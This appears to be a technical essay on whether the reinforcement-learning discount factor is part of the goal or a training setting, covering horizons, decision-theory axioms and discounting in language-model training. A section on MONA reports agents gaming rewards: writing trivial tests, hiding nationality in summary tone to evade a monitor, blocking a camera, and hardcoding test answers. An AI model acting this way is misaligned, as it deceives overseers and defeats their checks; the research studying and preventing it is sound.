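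Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against its earlier self, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller.

OpenAI also trained a second agent, called Rerun, whose horizon grew only from 180 to 360 seconds. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so OpenAI Five's last increase, to 840 seconds, wasn't necessary for that level of play. However, Rerun had the advantage of training in the finished environment from the start. Both agents began with a short horizon, so neither comparison shows whether that helped early on.

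### Replacing later rewards with approval

The safety argument for a short horizon applies even if the agent predicts perfectly. It concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject. In some reward hacks, an early action earns little itself but makes a later, undeserved reward possible.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such early actions. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) Ordinary training adjusts the action at step t to increase the expected value of

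r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

MONA adjusts it to increase only

r(t) + approval(t)

where approval(t) is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This is the same as setting γ to 0 and adding a new term to the reward. Later rewards don't appear in the second formula, so training never reinforces an action for making them easier to get. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

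In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A second model graded whether the test cases were correct, but ignored how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the first model's own test cases that the code passed.

Suppose easy and thorough test cases both earn a grade of 0.9, and the code then passes all of the easy ones but only 60% of the thorough ones. The grade counts for a tenth as much as the code's reward, so the total is 1.09 with easy tests and 0.69 with thorough ones. Ordinary training therefore favours easy tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns the same reward either way, so the agent has no reason to make its later job easier.

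The agents behaved as this reasoning predicts. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial test cases. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. Both received the same rewards for the same behaviour, and their training differed only in whether the second reward affected the first action. The setup was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer. It was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

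In the second test, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, the rewarded decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time.

The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

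The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. The experiment therefore supports the claim that later rewards can produce a hidden code more strongly than the claim that monitoring does.

The third test was a small grid world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earned a reward of 1, each step cost 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent could block the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. This earned more than pushing in one block if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent, with accurate approval, pushed in one block as intended.

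A fourth environment, a series of auctions with two bidders, gave no clear result. Farquhar and colleagues expected the bidders to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA. The bidders tried several ways of colluding but settled on competitive bidding under both methods.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent's foresight depends on the overseer's. If the approval is exactly the reward the best policy would get afterwards, the agent learns the best policy. If it is the reward a particular expert would get by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. It can do better, since it may find actions that the expert would recognise as good but wouldn't have thought of. But an action gets little approval if it is good only when followed by steps the expert wouldn't find.

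Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Looking only a short way ahead would do nothing but harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and leave nothing to hack. It is more useful when the reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants.

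The problem can return if an overseer tries to improve its judgement by observing what happens after each action. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the agent made after reading the summaries. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summaries' tone, because this led the copy to the rewarded decision. The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether a plan looks good in advance, which also makes the approval less accurate.

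A compromise is to count the real rewards for a few steps and then add the overseer's judgement of the position reached, as game-playing programs evaluate the position where their search stops. In the grid world, agents with inaccurate approval failed at very short horizons and blocked the camera at long ones, but an intermediate horizon still produced the intended behaviour. Finding such a horizon is harder when nobody can recognise the hack. Looking further ahead can also reduce the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent earns 91 by looking one step ahead and −91 by looking two steps ahead.

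MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming test, an agent could write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The agent still has a reason to impress the overseer with actions that only seem useful. The designer therefore has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which gets harder as the agent becomes able to do more in one step.

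Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for most systems at the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

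## Is the discount rate part of the goal or a setting of the method?

A designer who lowers γ to 0.65 because data is limited, or sets it to 0 when using MONA, still cares about the future. The designer is using γ as a setting of the method and judges the results by some other measure. Koopmans and Strotz, by contrast, used discounting to describe what a person wants. Researchers in reinforcement learning often write down a single γ without saying which role they intend. The role matters when an agent with a low γ passes up a larger, later reward. That choice is correct if γ is part of the goal, but it is a mistake caused by γ if the real goal is total or average reward.

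In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give an example of a choice that an agent faces repeatedly. Going left earns 1 immediately, and going right earns 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the choice, and the 2 arrives on the fifth. An ordinary discounting agent then goes right only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.84. But going right earns twice as much per step whatever the value of γ. Naik and colleagues accept that γ changes what such an agent does, but they argue that it doesn't belong in the statement of the goal when a task has no end. They base this on a result that Sutton and Barto also stress in their textbook.

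### Why γ drops out of a long-run average

Suppose a policy chooses each action from the current state alone. Let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s in the long run, r(s) the expected reward for a step from s, and P(s′ | s) the probability that the next state is s′. By the Bellman equation, the discounted value of s is

V(s) = r(s) + γ × the sum, over next states s′, of P(s′ | s) × V(s′)

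To score the whole policy with one number, take the average of V over the states that the policy itself visits, weighting each by d(s). Call this average J. Multiplying the equation by d(s) and adding up over all states gives

J = the sum of d(s) × r(s) + γ × the sum, over s and s′, of d(s) × P(s′ | s) × V(s′)

The first sum is the policy's average reward, g. In the second, adding d(s) × P(s′ | s) over all s gives the share of steps on which the agent arrives in s′. In the long run this equals the share of time it spends there, d(s′). The second sum is therefore the sum of d(s′) × V(s′), which is J again. So

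J = g + γJ, and therefore J = g / (1 − γ)

Changing γ multiplies every policy's J by the same positive number, so it can't change their order.

A shorter argument gives the same result. At a randomly chosen moment in the agent's long life, the expected reward is g, and it is also g at every later step. The expected discounted sum is therefore g + γg + γ²g + …, or g/(1 − γ). The same reasoning works for any weights that depend only on delay and have a finite total, which excludes hyperbolic weights because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

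We can check the result with a robot that is either at its base or at a distant site. At the base it can tidy up, which earns 1 and leaves it there, or travel to the site, which earns nothing. At the site it does a job that earns 3 and returns it to the base. A robot that always stays at the base averages 1 per step, while one that always travels earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, which averages 1.5.

| γ | Staying, from the base | Travelling, from the base | Travelling, from the site | Travelling, average of both states |
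|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.57 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 14.21 | 15.79 | 15.00 |

The last column equals 1.5/(1 − γ) in every row. The robot that stays is always at the base, so its J is given by the first column of values, 1/(1 − γ). Travelling therefore has 1.5 times the J of staying at every γ.

Sutton and Barto conclude that γ is a setting of the algorithm, not part of the objective. In the guest lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) likewise tells students that γ plays no role in defining the problem.

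A discounting agent does not always maximise its average reward, and Naik and colleagues themselves warn against inferring that it does. At a γ of 0.4, a robot at the base compares 1.67 for staying with 1.43 for travelling, and stays. J is higher for travelling because J counts the half of its time that the policy spends at the site, where a reward of 3 is imminent. A standard learning method leaves this out because it compares actions only from the state the agent is in.

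### Judging from a fixed start

Someone who thinks γ belongs to the goal can reject the averaging. If the owner switches the robot on at its base today and cares less about later rewards, the owner should rank policies by their value from the base. That ranking does depend on γ, since staying is better when γ is below 0.5 and travelling is better when it is above 0.5. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) defines performance this way, as the expected discounted return from the agent's initial state.

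Naik and colleagues reply that scoring an agent from a fixed starting state gives too much weight to the early part of its life. In a task that never ends, the agent may never return to that state, and most of the states it meets later may be nothing like it. They find it nonsensical to ask a long-lived agent to maximise short-term reward in such a task.

This is persuasive if the owner cares equally about every year of service, but such an owner has already rejected discounting and doesn't need the derivation. An owner who does discount thinks the early years deserve more weight, so calling their importance "undue" assumes the point in dispute.

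The derivation also assumes that all dates count equally. Averaging V over the agent's life means judging the future from every step and giving all these judgements the same weight. A reward at step j has weight 1 in the judgement from step j, γ in the judgement from the step before, γ² in the one before that, and so on. These weights add up to about 1/(1 − γ) for every j except the first few steps of the agent's life. The moving average of scores left an agent's preferences unchanged for much the same reason. So the result shows that a designer can't both discount and treat every moment of the agent's life as an equally good one to judge from, but it doesn't refute discounting.

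A designer could also choose some other set of states to judge from. Naik and colleagues allow that this might be useful in some applications, but the designer would have to tell the agent which states matter, much as designers already have to specify the reward.

### When no policy is best everywhere

For a small problem with a given γ, some policy has the highest discounted value in every state, so it is the best choice however the designer weights the states. But a large agent has to approximate. It usually chooses actions with a neural network that can't represent every possible policy, and the policy that is best in every state may be one of those it can't represent.

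Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, spending one step in each, and the rooms look identical on its camera. It has no memory, so it must press the same button in both. The left button earns 1 in room 1, the right button earns 1.1 in room 2, and neither earns anything in the other room. With a γ of 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Value from room 1 | Value from room 2 | Average of both rooms |
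|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.0 |
| Always right | 5.21 | 5.79 | 5.5 |

A robot that could tell the rooms apart would press left in room 1 and right in room 2, and would get the highest value from both. The usual definition of an optimal discounted policy requires the highest value in every state, and neither of this robot's policies meets that requirement. A designer who judges policies by their value from room 1 should choose left at this γ, and right if γ is above about 0.91. A designer who averages value over the states the robot visits should choose right at every γ.

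This is why Naik and colleagues say that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimisation problem. Their title slightly overstates the argument. The value from a fixed start is a single number for each policy, so an agent can try to maximise it even when it has to approximate. The difficulty arises only when the goal is defined as the best value in every state. But nearly every ambitious agent approximates, so its designer has to choose how to trade states off against each other, and that choice determines whether γ affects the goal.

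### What the axioms allow

Decision theorists have approached the question from the other side, by asking what preferences would put a discount factor into a goal. They start from expected-utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based on four axioms about lotteries:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
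- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. For an agent, the outcomes are whole histories, and the axioms allow any utility function over histories. Showing that this function is a sum of rewards, discounted or not, requires further axioms.

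In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis adds three. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions means that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same behaviour from the present state. Dynamic consistency means that an agent ranks its plans for later in the same way just before and just after it acts. Horizon continuity means that following one policy for a very long time and then switching to another is worth almost the same as never switching. Together with the original four, these axioms imply that

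value of an action = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected value of the next state

The discount factor Γ can differ for every state and action. A fixed γ satisfies the axioms too, but nothing in them requires it.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that no fixed γ can express. An agent walks forever along a cliff that has a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, going all the way down at once is worth 70, and doing so after one more step is worth 60. These values seem reasonable because the low path is best, reaching it sooner is better, and an agent that will never reach it is better off on the high path than on the middle one.

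With a fixed γ, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because taking that step before a future worth 80 gives a total worth 70. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle-path reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever must therefore be worth more than staying on the high path forever, the reverse of what the designer wanted. Variable discounting avoids this conflict, for example by giving a high step a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5, and a middle step a reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875.

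Γ can even exceed 1, so that later outcomes count for more, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Suppose an agent tries to stay on the high path, but half the time it slips to the middle and then jumps down to the low path. If each attempt has a reward of 25 and a Γ of 1.2, the plan's value U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. The value is finite because the agent slips often enough to keep the coefficient of U on the right-hand side, 1.2 × ½ = 0.6, below 1.

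Pitis also proved a result that favours treating γ as a setting. For any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have a best policy, and for any γ of at least 0 and below 1, a designer can find rewards that make the same policy best and give it the same value. If the agent is sure to find the best policy, the designer can choose whatever γ makes learning easiest. But the adjusted rewards can rank inferior policies wrongly. On the cliff, with a γ of 0.9, they give −30 for staying high forever and −20 for jumping to the middle path and staying there. Under Pitis's variable discounting for this example, the true values are 50 and −2. An agent that never discovers the low path would jump when it should have stayed. Choosing γ freely is therefore least reliable for agents that have to approximate, the same agents for which Naik and colleagues wanted to remove γ from the goal.

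Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a similar formula by adding one axiom, memorylessness. Under this axiom, an agent comparing two futures that follow the same past can ignore that past. They prove that each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it. A fixed γ is the special case in which all the multipliers are equal. Only a stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so that the utility is a plain sum of rewards. Additivity implies that an agent can improve each part of a history without regard to the others.

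In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues ask when maximising cumulative reward can express a goal. Their additional axiom is temporal γ-indifference. Take two futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and can depend on the step:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

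Bowling and colleagues state their axiom entirely in terms of choices between lotteries, so it doesn't presuppose utilities. If γ(t) is 1, for instance, someone who is equally likely to get A or B doesn't mind which one the extra step delays. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the original four exactly when some reward and discount for each step can express them. The axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can also exceed 1, and to additivity if γ(t) must equal 1.

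This is the best support for treating γ as part of the goal, because the designer's preferences determine the discount as well as the reward. The designer can also measure γ. For example, if doing nothing is worth 0, taking a step once is worth 10, and taking it twice in a row is worth 18, then the second step adds 8, and γ for that step is 8/10, or 0.8.

The axioms don't require a designer to discount. They also allow a γ of 1, which covers long-run averages because a policy with a higher average eventually has the higher running total and keeps it. Even if the goal includes a discount, the agent's algorithm doesn't need one. As Bowling and colleagues point out, a designer can multiply the rewards by the discounts before passing them to the agent, which then adds them up. But an instruction to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit can violate the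 independence and continuity axioms, in which case no choice of discounts can express it.

### Training with one γ and judging by another

Many researchers train agents with a γ below 1 and then report the undiscounted total reward. Zhang and colleagues examined this habit in PPO, where a critic learns to predict returns and an actor, which is the policy, learns from those predictions. Zhang and colleagues used six simulated-robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps and judged the agents by total reward. They tried γ values of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 for the critic. The best value was always below 1, even though 1 should have been correct for a goal with no discounting.

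Part of the reason is noise, because without discounting the critic learns from returns that include the randomness of every later reward. But a γ below 1 was still better when Zhang and colleagues trained the critic one step at a time, which reduces this noise. They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which usually helped or did no harm at a γ of 0.99 but made results significantly worse in four of the six tasks at a γ of 1. This suggests that the network was generalising poorly to situations it hadn't trained on.

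Another experiment separated the effect of noise from that of distance by having the critic predict undiscounted totals over a fixed number of steps. When the network learned only the horizons up to the one in use, the best horizon was usually shorter than the full task. When it had to learn every horizon up to 1,024 steps, whichever one was in use, the longest was almost always among the best. Short horizons therefore seem to have helped because they were easier for the network to learn, not because the agent benefited from giving later rewards less weight.

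Zhang and colleagues also considered a goal that is itself discounted from a fixed start. In theory, the actor should then multiply its update at each step t by γ^t, so that later steps count for less. Most programs omit this factor but keep the discounted critic. It is unclear what such a program maximises, and Chris Nota and Philip Thomas proved in 2020 that its updates don't follow the gradient of any fixed objective. Even so, the usual program achieved a higher discounted return than the theoretically correct one in 8 of 12 combinations of task and γ.

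The result changed when late rewards conflicted with early ones. Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward after the step at which γ^t fell below 0.05, which is about step 300 for a γ of 0.99. The usual program learned from the late steps as if they mattered as much as the early ones, and it did much worse than the correct program in 10 of the 12 cases. If the goal itself is discounted, a designer can't always treat γ as an adjustable setting of the critic.

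The genetic-algorithm study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the best γ can depend on other settings. The program has to find a hidden string of n bits and learns after each guess how many bits are right. In each round, the agent chooses how many candidate strings the program generates. The measure of success is the number of guesses the program needs, with no discounting. The agent's reward in each round is the gain in correct bits minus the number of guesses, so a γ of 1 matches the measure closely.

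Nguyen and colleagues used five values of γ to train agents that learn how good each action is. They also tried subtracting a constant from every reward, which encourages exploration because untried actions then look better by comparison. The table gives the average number of guesses per bit (lower is better) for the best policy found at n = 200. For comparison, a rule from mathematical theory needs 6.17 guesses per bit, and the best known policy needs 5.61.

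| γ | Plain reward | Reward minus a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 7.12 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 5.72 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 5.81 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 5.90 |

With the plain reward, a γ of 1 gave the lowest figure at all four sizes from 50 to 300 bits, though 0.9998 was often almost as good. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the runs. At a γ of 0.99 the weights add up to 100 steps, while good runs took about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 for 100 bits. With the constant subtracted, 0.99 was best at all four sizes. They suspect that the subtraction makes learning unstable when γ is higher. Another possible cause is that subtracting a constant in a task that ends also penalises each extra round, so at a γ of 1 the agent no longer minimises guesses alone. Either way, the best γ changed while the measure of success stayed the same, as we would expect if γ were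 a setting of the method.

The best γ also depended on the learning method. When the researchers used PPO and divided the rewards by n, the best γ was 1 at the three smaller sizes and 0.995 at the largest, but they found no clear pattern with the plain reward.

We can't learn from either study whether a designer ought to discount, because the researchers chose their measures of success in advance. But the studies do show that the γ in a program is poor evidence of what its designer wants.

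### Evidence about a particular system

The most direct evidence for a given system is whether its designer would still prefer a reward of 5 now to a reward of 6 in ten steps if the agent could predict perfectly, learn without noise and never break down. If so, some discounting is part of the goal, and the method of Bowling and colleagues can measure how much. If the designer wants a low γ only because data are scarce or training is unstable, the discount rate is a setting of the learning method.

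A designer who is unsure whether γ is part of the goal or a setting of the method can change the method while keeping the measure of success fixed. If γ is a setting, its best value should shift as the method improves. Jiang and colleagues found that the best value shifted when they gave a planner more data. Reward centering, which Naik and colleagues found helps more as γ approaches 1, should often shift it too. If γ is part of the goal, it is also part of the measure of success, so a better algorithm gives no reason to change it.

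Another way to test whether γ is part of the goal is to change the length of a time step. If γ is part of the goal, an engineer who shortens a controller's time step should adjust γ to keep the same horizon in seconds. If the engineer instead searches again for the γ that gives the best training results, that suggests γ was a setting of the method.

The owner's reaction to late failures may be the best evidence of whether the discount rate is part of the goal. An agent that maximises its discounted return from the start, with a γ of 0.99, has very little reason to avoid losses after step 300. If such losses would dismay the owner, that γ doesn't describe what the owner wants.

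## Does favouring early success cost success?

A discounting agent may accept a higher risk of failure in order to finish sooner. Language-model training is a good setting for measuring how much this lowers the success rate. When a model answers a mathematics problem, a checker usually gives a single reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without discounting, the model's expected return is its probability of answering correctly. With γ below 1, a correct answer is worth less the longer the model takes, so training also rewards brevity. Because the task always ends, the return is finite even without discounting, so the designer can compare success rates at different values of γ, including γ = 1.

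Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. But a model trained without discounting has little reason to stop writing, unless it might hit the length limit before answering. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) mention in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* a model that worked through as many as 13 solutions before answering, even on questions as simple as 2 + 3. They proposed multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token (a word or part of one) of reasoning.

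### The break-even point

Suppose a quick policy succeeds with probability p after n steps, and a slower one succeeds with probability q after n + d steps. At the start, the first is worth p × γ^n and the second q × γ^(n+d). Dividing both by q × γ^n shows that the agent prefers the quick policy when

p / q > γ^d

The left side is the quick policy's success as a share of the slower policy's, and the right side is the smallest share at which, under the discount, saving d steps makes up for the lost success.

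For example, let the quick policy succeed 60% of the time in 8 turns and the slower one 80% of the time in 16.

| γ | 60% in 8 turns | 80% in 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| 0.965 | 0.451 | 0.452 |
| 0.99 | 0.554 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

At a γ of 0.95, the agent chooses the quick policy, which fails twice as often as the slower one. It switches to the slower policy once γ rises above the eighth root of 0.75, which is just under 0.965. At 0.99 it chooses the slower policy, but it would choose the quick one if the slower policy took 29 extra turns instead of 8. If the quick policy succeeds at least as often as the slower one, the agent prefers it at every γ below 1, and discounting does not reduce its chance of success.

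Only the length of successful attempts matters in this calculation. A failed attempt is worth 0 whether it takes ten steps or a thousand, so discounting gives an agent no reason to abandon a hopeless problem early, although a fixed penalty for every step would.

The same trade-off determines when an agent should stop checking its work. Suppose a model can write several solutions to a problem, each with an independent 30% chance of being right, and always recognises a right one. Without discounting, more solutions are always better. If each solution takes one step and γ is 0.95, the return peaks at six solutions, which succeed 88% of the time. A user who pays for every token may be happy to stop there. Xiang and colleagues plotted a similar peak for a model that picks the best of many samples. They suggest training a model with several discount factors, each tied to a prompt such as "Take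 as much time as needed", so that the user can choose.

### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

If γ is close enough to 1, discounting should remove only the steps that don't help. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for tasks with a maximum length and a single right-or-wrong reward at the end. Their proof starts from an approximation that holds when γ is near 1:

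return ≈ p × [1 − (1 − γ) × (L − 1)]

Here p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. As γ approaches 1, the term containing L approaches zero while a difference in p keeps its full size, so eventually L matters only between policies with the same p. A Blackwell optimal policy, which is best for every γ close enough to 1, therefore has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts on average.

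The theorem does not establish how close γ must be to 1. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a value of γ that is guaranteed to be safe, but its distance from 1 shrinks extremely fast as the number of states grows. For a language model, every possible sequence of tokens is a state, so the guarantee is no use for choosing γ. Instead, they searched for the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy on the training questions.

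They discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and counted only the reasoning tokens before the answer. When they counted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by half a point to one point. The model had started omitting formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropping zeros from long numbers. They also limited how far each update could move the model, because a model that changes too quickly under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

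| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

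Answers became 13% to 22% shorter in the first four rows, and accuracy barely changed. The apparent gain on AIME is fewer than two questions out of 30.

Ayoub and colleagues included only values of γ that didn't hurt training accuracy, so we can't tell from their table whether discounts usually do harm. The table does show that each of these models had a harmless discount that shortened its answers considerably. The accuracy figures are better evidence than the selection rule suggests, because they come from questions outside the training set. When the researchers kept lowering γ in a separate test on a smaller model, the answers kept getting shorter and accuracy eventually fell.

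### Losses on tasks with many turns

Discounting did much more damage in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps where an agent takes up to 50 turns to carry out a request. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents there with rewards for partial progress. One request, for example, is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. After each turn, a program checks what fraction of the required changes the agent has made, and the reward for that turn is half of any increase in the fraction. Completing the whole task adds a reward of 1. The credit for each turn is its own reward plus all later rewards, each multiplied by γ for each turn of delay.

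They compared a γ of 0.95 with a γ of 1. They also tried a mixed version, which applied the discount only when all sampled attempts at a task succeeded. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 throughout | γ = 0.95 only where every attempt succeeded | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
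| 9 billion | 68.2 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 74.3 | 78.7 |

The 3-point gap for the smallest model is only slightly larger than the spread between the discounted runs. The 10- and 14-point gaps for the larger two are harder to dismiss, although the discounted runs varied a lot at those sizes too. Removing the discount from GiGPO, another training method, made no real difference at the smallest size but added 5.5 and 17.4 points at the larger two.

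Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. If an agent adds one more turn before a reward, every earlier turn gets 5% less credit for that reward, even if the extra turn was a sensible check. In groups from discounted training where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. When they recalculated the credit with γ = 1, that share fell to between 5% and 16%.

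The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks. We can use the break-even rule to check whether the discount justified them. In the next table, "share kept" is the success rate with discounting divided by the rate without it, and "share required" is 0.95 raised to the number of turns saved.

| Model and difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 and 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 and 0.95 | Share kept | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
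| 4 billion, easy | 18.4, 15.5 | 93.3%, 92.6% | 99% | 86% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9, 20.2 | 73.8%, 69.0% | 93% | 83% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7, 29.3 | 20.2%, 17.9% | 89% | 80% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4, 14.0 | 95.2%, 88.6% | 93% | 88% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5, 18.0 | 78.7%, 64.8% | 82% | 84% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2, 24.1 | 19.4%, 9.8% | 51% | 69% |

With the smaller model, the discounted agent gave up some success for speed, and the discount justified the trade. The larger model gave up so much success that the slower policy would have earned a higher discounted return. On hard tasks it lost half its successes to save seven turns, when the discount would justify losing less than a third. This comparison is rough, because it treats average turn counts as the lengths of successful attempts and ignores the rewards for partial progress. But the gap on hard tasks is wide enough that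 something other than a preference for speed probably contributed.

One possible explanation is that the agent learned a general habit of finishing early. The mixed version discounted only where every attempt had succeeded, where finishing sooner should not reduce success, yet the two larger models' success rates still fell by more than 4 points. Ma and colleagues sampled eight attempts per task, and eight successes are weak evidence that a short method is reliable, since a method that works 92% of the time will succeed in all eight about half the time. The same network also handles every task, so a habit that is safe on easy tasks can spread to hard ones. With the mixed version, the 9-billion-parameter model took three fewer turns on hard tasks, and its success rate there fell from 19.4% to 15.4%.

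Another possible cause is a conflict within the training signal. Ma and colleagues discounted the credit for individual turns but added a second, undiscounted term that compared whole attempts. When every attempt succeeded, the second term was zero, so nothing offset the discount's bias toward short attempts.

### When the quick way is also the best way

A number-guessing game gives the opposite result. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to find a hidden number from 1 to 50, with the reply "higher" or "lower" after each guess. The best strategy is binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the remaining range and takes at most six guesses. With a γ of 0.9 per turn, the model learned binary search. In a sample game with a γ of 0.999, it used all ten guesses, including one on a number it had already tried.

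Suppose only the correct guess earns a reward and the player has 50 guesses. Counting up from 1 and binary search then both always succeed, so an undiscounted agent has no reason to prefer either. With a γ of 0.9, binary search is worth 0.67 on average and counting up is worth 0.20. With a γ of 0.999, the values are 0.996 and 0.976, a difference that a learning agent could easily miss. The discount is useful here because it creates a clear preference for binary search, which succeeds just as often as counting up. If the player has only ten guesses, binary search also succeeds more often.

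Liu and colleagues present this as a reason to avoid training methods that treat a whole conversation as one action, which in effect fixes γ at 1. To make agents efficient, designers who use those methods often strictly limit the number of turns. However, Liu and colleagues left γ at 1 for their own mathematics and coding tasks.

### Separate discount factors for separate rewards

A designer can also discount one reward and leave another alone. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a model that had started to pad its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. They penalised the repeated tokens and gave the penalty its own discount factor. The return from token t onwards became

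the sum, over all k from 0, of γc^k × correctness reward at t + k + γp^k × repetition penalty at t + k

where γc applies to correctness and γp to repetition. They tried values of 1, 0.999 and 0.99, with answers of up to 14,336 tokens.

A low discount factor for the repetition penalty (γp) worked well. At 0.99, half of the weight falls within 69 tokens, so the penalty applies mainly to the repeated text and what led directly to it. A low discount factor for the correctness reward (γc) made the results worse. The model switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suspect that too few tokens were getting credit. At a γc of 0.99, a useful step 1,000 tokens before the answer gets about 0.004% of the credit that the answer gets, compared with 37% at 0.999. In many of their other experiments, they used a γc of 1 and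 a γp of 0.99.

This harm arose because the early steps got so little credit that training could hardly improve them. The break-even rule describes a different case, in which an agent knows from the start what each policy is worth and chooses the quicker one. With an even lower γ, a reward given at the end would train only the last few tokens, so MONA, which sets γ to 0, needs an overseer to approve each step.

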